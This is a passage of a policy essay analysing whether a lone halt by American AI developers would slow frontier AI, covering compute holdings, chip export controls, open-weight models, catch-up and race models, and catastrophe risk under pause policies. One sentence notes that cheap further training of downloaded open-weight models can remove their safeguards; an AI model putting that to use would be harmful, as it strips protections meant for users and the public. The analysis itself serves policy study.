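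A country's announcement that it is willing to stop gives its rival no reason to believe it. In both versions of the game above, a country is better off if its rival stops, even if it plans to race itself, so it would say this whether or not it was sincere. An offer to accept inspectors before the rival stops is more informative, because a country planning to cheat would have something to lose by making it.

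The terms of a conditional pledge matter as much as its sincerity, because whoever makes the pledge also chooses the condition and can choose one that will never be met. Perfect verification would be such a condition, and China's acceptance of permanent inferiority might be. A serious pledge would specify which developers have to stop, what work they have to give up, what evidence would be good enough, and how soon the pledger would follow. Neither the employees' letter nor Amodei's three steps settles all of this. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a September appeal for the frontier companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, which would supply some of the missing terms. An agreement among the American companies wouldn't bind China, but it would commit the companies to specific terms while they wait for one that does.

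## How many developers could carry on if the leaders stopped

Far fewer developers can push the AI frontier than can match it. Matching it means building a model about as good as today's best, with those models and the published research to learn from. Setting off an intelligence explosion would require pushing the frontier, which means building something better. A developer that promises to stop once its rivals do therefore has to decide whether to count every rival that can match the frontier or only those that can push it.

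### What carrying on requires

The scarcest requirement is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. The research institute Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations a second. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

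OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs that produced its models. A developer pushing the frontier has to run those experiments, including the ones that fail, but one that only wants to match the frontier can skip many of them because it already knows roughly what works.

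The price of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of carrying on. Early reports said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model for $6 million, but that figure covers roughly one final run. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion, which covers the hardware that made the research possible. Single runs are also getting larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, and that one frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030.

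Most companies already cannot afford a whole frontier programme. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, and testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on China that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, enough to cover OpenAI's 2025 bill but only about a third of its 2026 one. Smaller Chinese developers have far less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one recent year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

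Electricity is less of a problem for China than for the United States. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as about 1.5 million American homes, and their capacity had tripled in each of the previous two years. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and TIME identifies chips as the constraint on Chinese AI companies.

Skilled staff are harder to count. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, notes that Chinese researchers move to the United States for the pay and for access to more compute. An American halt would remove the second reason, so some might go home. The AI Futures Project considers a Chinese advantage of two to four times in researchers negligible, because in its model of an intelligence explosion, a thousand times as many top researchers with the same compute would speed up progress only 25 times. But if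 the same relationship holds at smaller scales, four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover the five developers it believes had the most:

| Developer | Compute (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
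| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, and perhaps 16 million of those were already running, so the five used well under half of the world's AI compute.

American companies also own much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world total. All except Meta rent some of their share to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

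But that 5% leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the chips that China bought legally or made itself brings the total inside the country to about 1.8 million. Rented chips provide about a quarter of all the compute Chinese companies use, according to Institute for Progress research cited in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). On that basis, including rented chips brings the total to about 2.4 million.

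Other estimates are close. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the number at 2.7 million by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating how much work they do, but says the second method involves a lot of guessing.

The smuggling figure could be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips use power as efficiently as OpenAI's, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

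These figures replace an older set that people still quote. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected little change through 2027. By the end of 2025, China had about 9% of the world total inside its borders, or 12% counting rented chips, while five American companies alone held more than 70%. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because one counts chips by country and the other by owner. But Wang's recent estimate that America has seven times China's compute also suggests that the gap has widened from fivefold in 2024.

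### Where the next chips come from

A developer that carries on for years also needs new chips, both to replace old ones and to expand. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use, and Google designs its own, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures both. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands has managed to build. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processors running. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American company Micron.

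China is trying to build each of these stages at home. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, but export controls keep SMIC from buying the best equipment. SMIC remains stuck at the older 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The AI Futures Project notes that one of Huawei's recent systems needed about twice as much chip area and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance.

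Memory is improving faster. The Chinese memory maker CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Higher prices account for part of the rise, and the figure covers all of CXMT's memory, so it doesn't show how much memory China can make for AI chips.

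China still makes few AI chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so Huawei's output equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. If China lost every other source of chips, this would expand the stock inside the country by 9% to 22% in a year, before subtracting chips that wear out. By comparison, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025. Other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's chip unit, would add some chips to Huawei's total. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly.

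China still has other sources of advanced chips, but they are shrinking. The American government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China. Parekh reports that the Chinese government had already been blocking imports of Nvidia chips.

Two days later the United States restricted the rental route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

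The rule matters a great deal to Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K3. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and it has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. But the rule controls shipments of chips, not rentals. A bill that would control rentals passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

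### Three cases

How many developers remain depends on who stops. The table gives a rough count based on each developer's compute, money and released models.

| Who stops | Could push the frontier | Could match it, or come close |
|---|---|---|
| One of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The other two, and probably Meta and SpaceXAI | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai; perhaps MiniMax and Tencent |
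| All US companies | A combined Chinese project; perhaps Alibaba or ByteDance alone | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai; perhaps MiniMax, Tencent and Mistral |
| The US and China | Probably nobody for some years | Perhaps Mistral or a new state-backed project |

If one leading company stopped, at least two others could advance the frontier immediately, and Meta and SpaceXAI have enough compute to try. Microsoft and Amazon might too, though Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they devote to their own models. The halt could also directly strengthen a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. If Anthropic stopped and gave up the lease, SpaceXAI could take back compute equal to roughly half its total at the end of 2025. There is therefore a very strong case that one company's halt would not prevent an intelligence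 explosion.

If every American company stopped, the remaining developers would include the six Chinese companies that Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examines: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Tencent also makes models but has lagged slightly. None of them is close to OpenAI in compute. If Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between the compute of the leading American and Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, the largest Chinese developer had about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024, when it was advancing the state of the art. The same amount might not be enough to do so now, since the easier advances have already been made.

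The Chinese government could overcome this by combining its developers' compute. The AI Futures Project imagined China putting two-thirds of its compute into one national project. Today that would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. If the project served no customers, it could use all of it for research, almost twice OpenAI's research compute at that time. But other Chinese companies would have to give up most of their chips. China also rents about a quarter of its compute abroad, and it could lose much of that if the American government tightened its rules along with the halt.

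eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Chinese researchers at a Beijing conference saw less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. That estimate assumes the leaders keep making progress. Passing a competitor that has stopped is much easier, so the estimate doesn't show that China would fail to advance the frontier after an American halt.

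If the United States and China both stopped, many organisations would still be making AI, but none on the scale needed to continue frontier development. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), using data from Stanford University and Epoch AI, counts 1,618 AI models from the United States, 849 from China and 1,218 from everywhere else. Developers elsewhere that have trained large language models include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and a state research institute in the United Arab Emirates. But most models in such counts are far behind the frontier, and these developers have never had nearly as much compute as the American leaders.

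A rich government could afford to change that by spending $16 billion a year, hiring researchers from the halted companies and renting chips. But most of the chips available to rent belong to American companies, and making new ones depends on factories and machines in a handful of countries. The project would be hard to start if those countries objected, so its chances depend partly on how much of the world the halt covers.

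### What open-weight models change

Developers can no longer withdraw some of the best models, because others have downloaded the weights. Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire calls it probably the best open-weight model. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Some of these models run on American hardware (Bresnick, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026).

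Modifying such a model can be very cheap. The compute needed to train a model is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data:

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

If one developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens and another downloads it and continues training it on 3 billion, the second developer uses one ten-thousandth of the compute, because the model has the same number of parameters. That can be enough to remove safeguards or specialise the model for a particular job. Teaching it substantially new abilities usually takes much more compute, because the model has to attempt difficult tasks many times and learn from the results.

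Even well-resourced companies benefit from this shortcut. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta used Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, to help train its Muse Spark model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open publication also helps Chinese developers improve their models faster by letting them build on each other's work. After an American halt, open publication would give them some of the benefits of a national project without combining their chips.

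Open weights therefore make the number of developers that can come close to the frontier much larger and harder to know. They have less effect on the number that can advance it, because someone who downloads a model doesn't get the compute for experiments. This could change if a published model became good enough to do AI research by itself. Anyone could then use it to do research, but the number of copies they could run and experiments they could carry out would still depend on how many chips they had. Developers can also stop publishing the weights of new models. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, and others could do the same.

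### How better algorithms add to the count

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so more developers become able to match a fixed frontier even if nobody buys more chips. Suppose reaching today's frontier takes 600,000 H100-equivalents, about what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that the tenth-largest developer has half of the fifth-largest developer's compute, the fifteenth has a third of it, and so on down the ranking.

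| Years from now | Compute needed | Developers with enough, if nobody expands | Developers with enough, if everyone's compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 67,000 | 45 | 180 |

The rate and the distribution are both assumptions. Many organisations with enough chips would lack the staff or the desire to build a frontier model, and algorithms might improve more slowly after a halt, because the leaders do much of the research. But doubling is a modest assumption about chips, since Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

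Few of the 45 developers in the example could push the frontier at the leaders' old pace, because that pace depended on compute growing even faster. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI points out that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing a third faster than the world total, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could still push the frontier, but more slowly. If algorithms kept improving at the assumed rate, in a little over two years it could reach a level that now takes ten times its compute.

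## How quickly the others would catch up

Estimates of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones range from two to nine months. These estimates measure the raw lead, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. The two can differ a lot, because a follower that copies the leader will slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

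### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, takes the best Chinese model on each day, and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. It found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was never less than four months.

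By contrast, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points. The gap has since narrowed on other measures too. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October.

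Estimates of the gap in months have shrunk much less. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This is a reasonable proxy for the Chinese gap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

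### Why the measures disagree

Percentage gaps between scores are the least informative of these figures. A 39-point lead on Arena means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is close to a tie. Expressed as a percentage, that lead is 2.7%, but this number depends on where the scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same lead would be 1.6%. A small difference in scores can also represent many months of work if progress is slow, or very few if it is fast. People voting on everyday questions may not notice an advantage that appears only on hard ones.

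The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests in advance and kept some of them private, so no developer could have trained for those. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private software engineering test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

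Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had an equally uneven record in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did on about 20.

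Release dates distort the comparison too. A commenter in a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Someone pointed out in reply that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February but hadn't released it, and estimated the true gap at about six months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they seem to release theirs sooner after training.

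Epoch AI's figure depends on what counts as catching up. Its four-month average treats an open-weight model as level with an older American one if their scores are too close to tell apart. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average is six months. The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November 2025. Kimi K3 followed only three months after K2.6 and scored 13 points higher on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026).

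Setting off an intelligence explosion requires models that can do long and unfamiliar research tasks. Private tests and long tasks are therefore the best guide to how far behind other developers are, and Chinese models do worst on those. AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. A fair estimate of the raw lead in mid-2026 is six to eight months, and the lead inside American companies may be longer.

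### What happens after the leader stops

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* contains a simple model of catching up. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. It also benefits from diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's ideas, publications, models and staff. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap *G* each month, so:

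*follower's speed = a + δG*

While the leader keeps moving, there is always something new to learn from it. Once it stops, every month of copying leaves less to copy the next month. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, and it reaches zero after:

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, *G* is the gap on the day the leader stops, and *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research on that day. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the raw lead is *G* ÷ (*a* + δ*G*). Dividing one by the other gives:

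*catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

As diffusion approaches zero, this ratio approaches 1, and the time the follower needs to catch up approaches the raw lead. The ratio is higher the more the follower has relied on the leader.

Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's estimates, taking six months for the raw lead and twelve for the catch-up time. That ratio of 2 requires *u* to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplied 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt. The table gives the gap in months of work at the leader's old pace.

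| Months since the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with the leader's old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes half the gap in under four months and takes another eight months to close the rest. By the time it catches up, it is advancing at a fifth of the leader's former pace because its own research is its only remaining source of progress.

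Gan gets diffusion's 80% share by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's twelve-month figure, so the 80% can't also be evidence that catching up would take twelve months. The share is also sensitive to the raw lead. If catching up still takes a year, it has to be 94% for a four-month lead but only 58% for an eight-month one.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down keeps giving the follower something to learn. Suppose it moves at a steady pace *p*. Each month it adds *p* to the gap, while the follower takes away *a* + δ*G*. The gap therefore moves towards the size at which these balance:

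*(p − a) ÷ δ*

If *p* is at least as large as *a*, the follower never catches up. If *p* is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first. In the worked example, the leader could slow to a fifth of its old pace and stay ahead indefinitely.

A leading country that slowed to half its old pace for years would use up some of the time it was counting on for a later halt. Its lead would shrink towards 2.2 months of work, which the follower could make up in 6.8 months if the leader then halted.

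Gan also builds a fuller version in which progress accelerates, as compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. It covers the takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets through this period in 18 months. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower again takes twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. A leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research can cut that share to about 0.86% without losing the lead. The figure is so low because the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, and because research speed in the model grows only with the square root of compute (50% × 0.131² ≈ 0.86%).

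### How a lone pause changes the risk

The fuller version of the model includes the danger that each country's AI causes a catastrophe. This danger rises with the AI's capability and speed of progress, and falls as the country learns more about safety. The follower learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed. Gan runs each policy under two assumptions. Under the first, the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by using its own AI to intervene. Under the second, the follower continues, and its AI remains dangerous until it completes the takeoff too.

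| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Twelve-month pause, all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, capability research at full speed | 57% | 99% |
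| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |

The pause with safety research works very well if the leader restarts, wins, and can make everyone safe. If winning doesn't stop the follower, the pause achieves little, because the follower still goes through the whole dangerous period knowing much less about safety. Sharing what the leader has learned helps far more than a longer lead would. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% falls to 47%.

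The leader also has to use the time well. A pause that gives all compute to customers also lasts a year but lowers the risk only from 80% to 71%. That resembles the AI Futures Project's full stop, which would gain time but leave no compute for the safety research that makes the time useful.

The limit on risk, which the AI Futures Project prefers, and the project's rule on older models reduce the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. Surprisingly, both rules make the world more dangerous when a follower is racing behind the leader.

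In the model, three-quarters of the leader's danger at full speed comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three months. The risk limit and the rule on older models both lengthen this stage. The leader has already developed the most powerful methods by then, so the follower has much to copy and plenty of time to copy it. The follower gets close to the leader, with highly capable AI but only half the usual safety research. Its contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the risk limit and 36 under the rule on older models. Fixed quotas avoid much of this by spreading the delay over the whole takeoff.

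This is a good reason to worry about the timing of a slowdown, but it doesn't show that a risk limit has to backfire. The simulated limit is based only on the leader's own risk, and the follower doesn't respond to anything the leader does. A regulator that could see a rival catching up could loosen the limit, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

The inputs are also illustrative. The 18 months and the leader's 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical case, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger. When Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months, the best one-sided pause leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%. That pause should also begin around month 15 instead of immediately. The comparisons between policies are more useful than any single percentage, but they may also change with different assumptions.

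### How much Chinese developers depend on American work

The catch-up time depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The table varies that share in Gan's fuller model while keeping the six-month lead. The catch-up times are Gan's, except in the 24% row. That row and the last column follow from the same equations, and the last column assumes that the leader never restarts. At full speed, the leader would have completed the takeoff in month 18.

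| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Follower's own research, compared with the leader's pace | Catch-up time | Follower completes the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | Month 48 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | Month 37 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | Month 31 |
| 24% | 53% | 6.9 months | Month 28 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | Month 24 |

A permanent national halt delays the end of the takeoff by six months even if the follower copies nothing, and by two and a half years using Gan's figures. The delay can be much longer than the catch-up time because a follower that depended on the leader remains slow after it catches up. This strongly supports the claim that a lone national halt would cause some delay, provided the follower doesn't respond by working much harder.

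A halt by one company looks much worse. Its nearest rival is probably another American company a few months behind, with similar compute. In the same model, a rival three months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in about two and a half months without copying anything. It would complete the takeoff in month 19, only one month later than without the halt.

For China, compute is the best reason to doubt the top row's twelve-month catch-up time. By Gan's calculation, that row assumes the follower's research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. But Parrack's estimate gives the leading Chinese company about 29% of its American counterpart's compute, and research about 53% as fast. That matches the 24% row, where catching up takes about seven months. It would also raise the share of compute a slowing leader must keep in capability research from 0.86%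 to about 14%, so the AI Futures Project's 5% quota would no longer protect the lead. Twelve months therefore looks too long, unless Chinese companies use their chips much less effectively or most of what they call research consists of reproducing American results.

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers copy American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found Chinese organisations distilling American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at other tasks. That is plausible, because American companies try to stop their public models from helping with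 such attacks, which leaves less for a Chinese company to copy. But Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, may have put less effort into that skill. None of this shows how much slower Chinese progress would be without distillation.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that come from the United States. They think distillation deserves particular attention, but their American sources also include smuggled chips, training environments (practice tasks for AI models) that Chinese companies buy, espionage, returning staff, and the use of American models at work. Many of these would remain useful after an American halt. A smuggled chip doesn't stop working when the gap closes, and a researcher who has returned to China can keep producing new ideas. Gan's equation treats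 all help from the leader as fading, so counting everything American as diffusion would exaggerate how much a follower slows down.

Publication and staffing data suggest that China has substantial AI research ability. Chinese work received 20.6% of all citations in AI research in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American work, according to Rogelberg. But citations measure influence among researchers, and they don't capture the many important methods that frontier companies keep secret. Rogelberg also cites a Stanford and Hoover Institution study of the people behind DeepSeek's five most important papers, nearly all of whom had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those had gone back. Those who returned brought American knowledge with them, but most of the team didn't need to leave China to build a model close to the frontier.

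Events in November 2026 nearly tested what happens when China loses access to American work. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation just as the American government restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that the two measures together were delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

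Stopping distillation while American companies continue differs from an American halt, but both deprive Chinese developers of new material. On Gan's original figures, halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. A follower that had always relied less on the leader would catch up sooner because its own research would be stronger, but one that suddenly lost access to the leader's work would not have that advantage.

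We can't tell from the delays how much of the damage came from the lost copying and how much from the lost chips. Moonshot's forecast suggests that the chips matter a great deal. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If diffusion supplied 80% of Moonshot's progress and required no chips, losing all of its own research would lengthen the interval only to seven and a half months. Either Moonshot's own research supplies much more than 20% of its progress, or copying also takes a lot of compute. In the second case, tighter chip controls during an American halt would slow both a follower's own research and its copying, which Gan's model treats as needing no compute.

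## Whether a lone halt would lead rivals to stop or to speed up

The catch-up times in Gan's model assume that a follower doesn't react when the leader stops. A real rival might stop too, slow down because nobody is ahead of it any more, or put more money and chips into a race it now thinks it can win.

### The same halt in two games

The payoffs used earlier for a confident country and a frightened one also show how a rival would respond to a halt. In each cell below, the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the rival's. If both are confident of controlling the AI, they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

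| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Leader continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are afraid of losing control, they are in an assurance game:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Leader continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the leader visibly stops, a confident rival continues, as it would have done anyway, but a frightened rival stops if it expects the leader to stay stopped. The leader's fears don't affect the rival's choice. A leader frightened by its own models may still face a confident rival, and its payoff from stopping is then 0.

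A leader that halts can sometimes persuade even a confident rival to stop by threatening to resume. Suppose the rival values continuing at 4 while the leader is stopped and at 1 once the leader resumes, and values a joint halt at 3 throughout. The rival does better by stopping if the leader would otherwise resume before two-thirds of the period has passed. A permanent, unconditional halt gives a confident rival no such reason to stop. The threat fails if the rival can win before the leader resumes, or if it suspects that the leader would cheat on a joint halt.

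The tables leave out the possibility that the rival speeds up. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race and found that both competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows. A temporary halt could have that effect, because the follower gains on a leader that intends to resume. If the leader has left for good, the follower has less reason to hurry, unless somebody else is close behind it.

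### What the race models find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

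Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is higher by an amount Δ. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than:

*s = Δ ÷ e*

With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without losing the race, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. How long a leader can slow down therefore depends on the size of its lead and how much its rival minds losing.

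Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and extra information make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have total enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the risk averages 67%, because the teams often discover that they are nearly level. Adding a third team raises the risk without information from 50% to 67%, so it would fall back to 50% if one of the three dropped out for good.

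This gives limited support to a lone halt. The model treats every team as equally able and willing to be careful, an assumption rejected by those who argue that a halt would leave AI in worse hands. It also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it can show whether rivals would take more or less care after a halt, but not whether they would join it.

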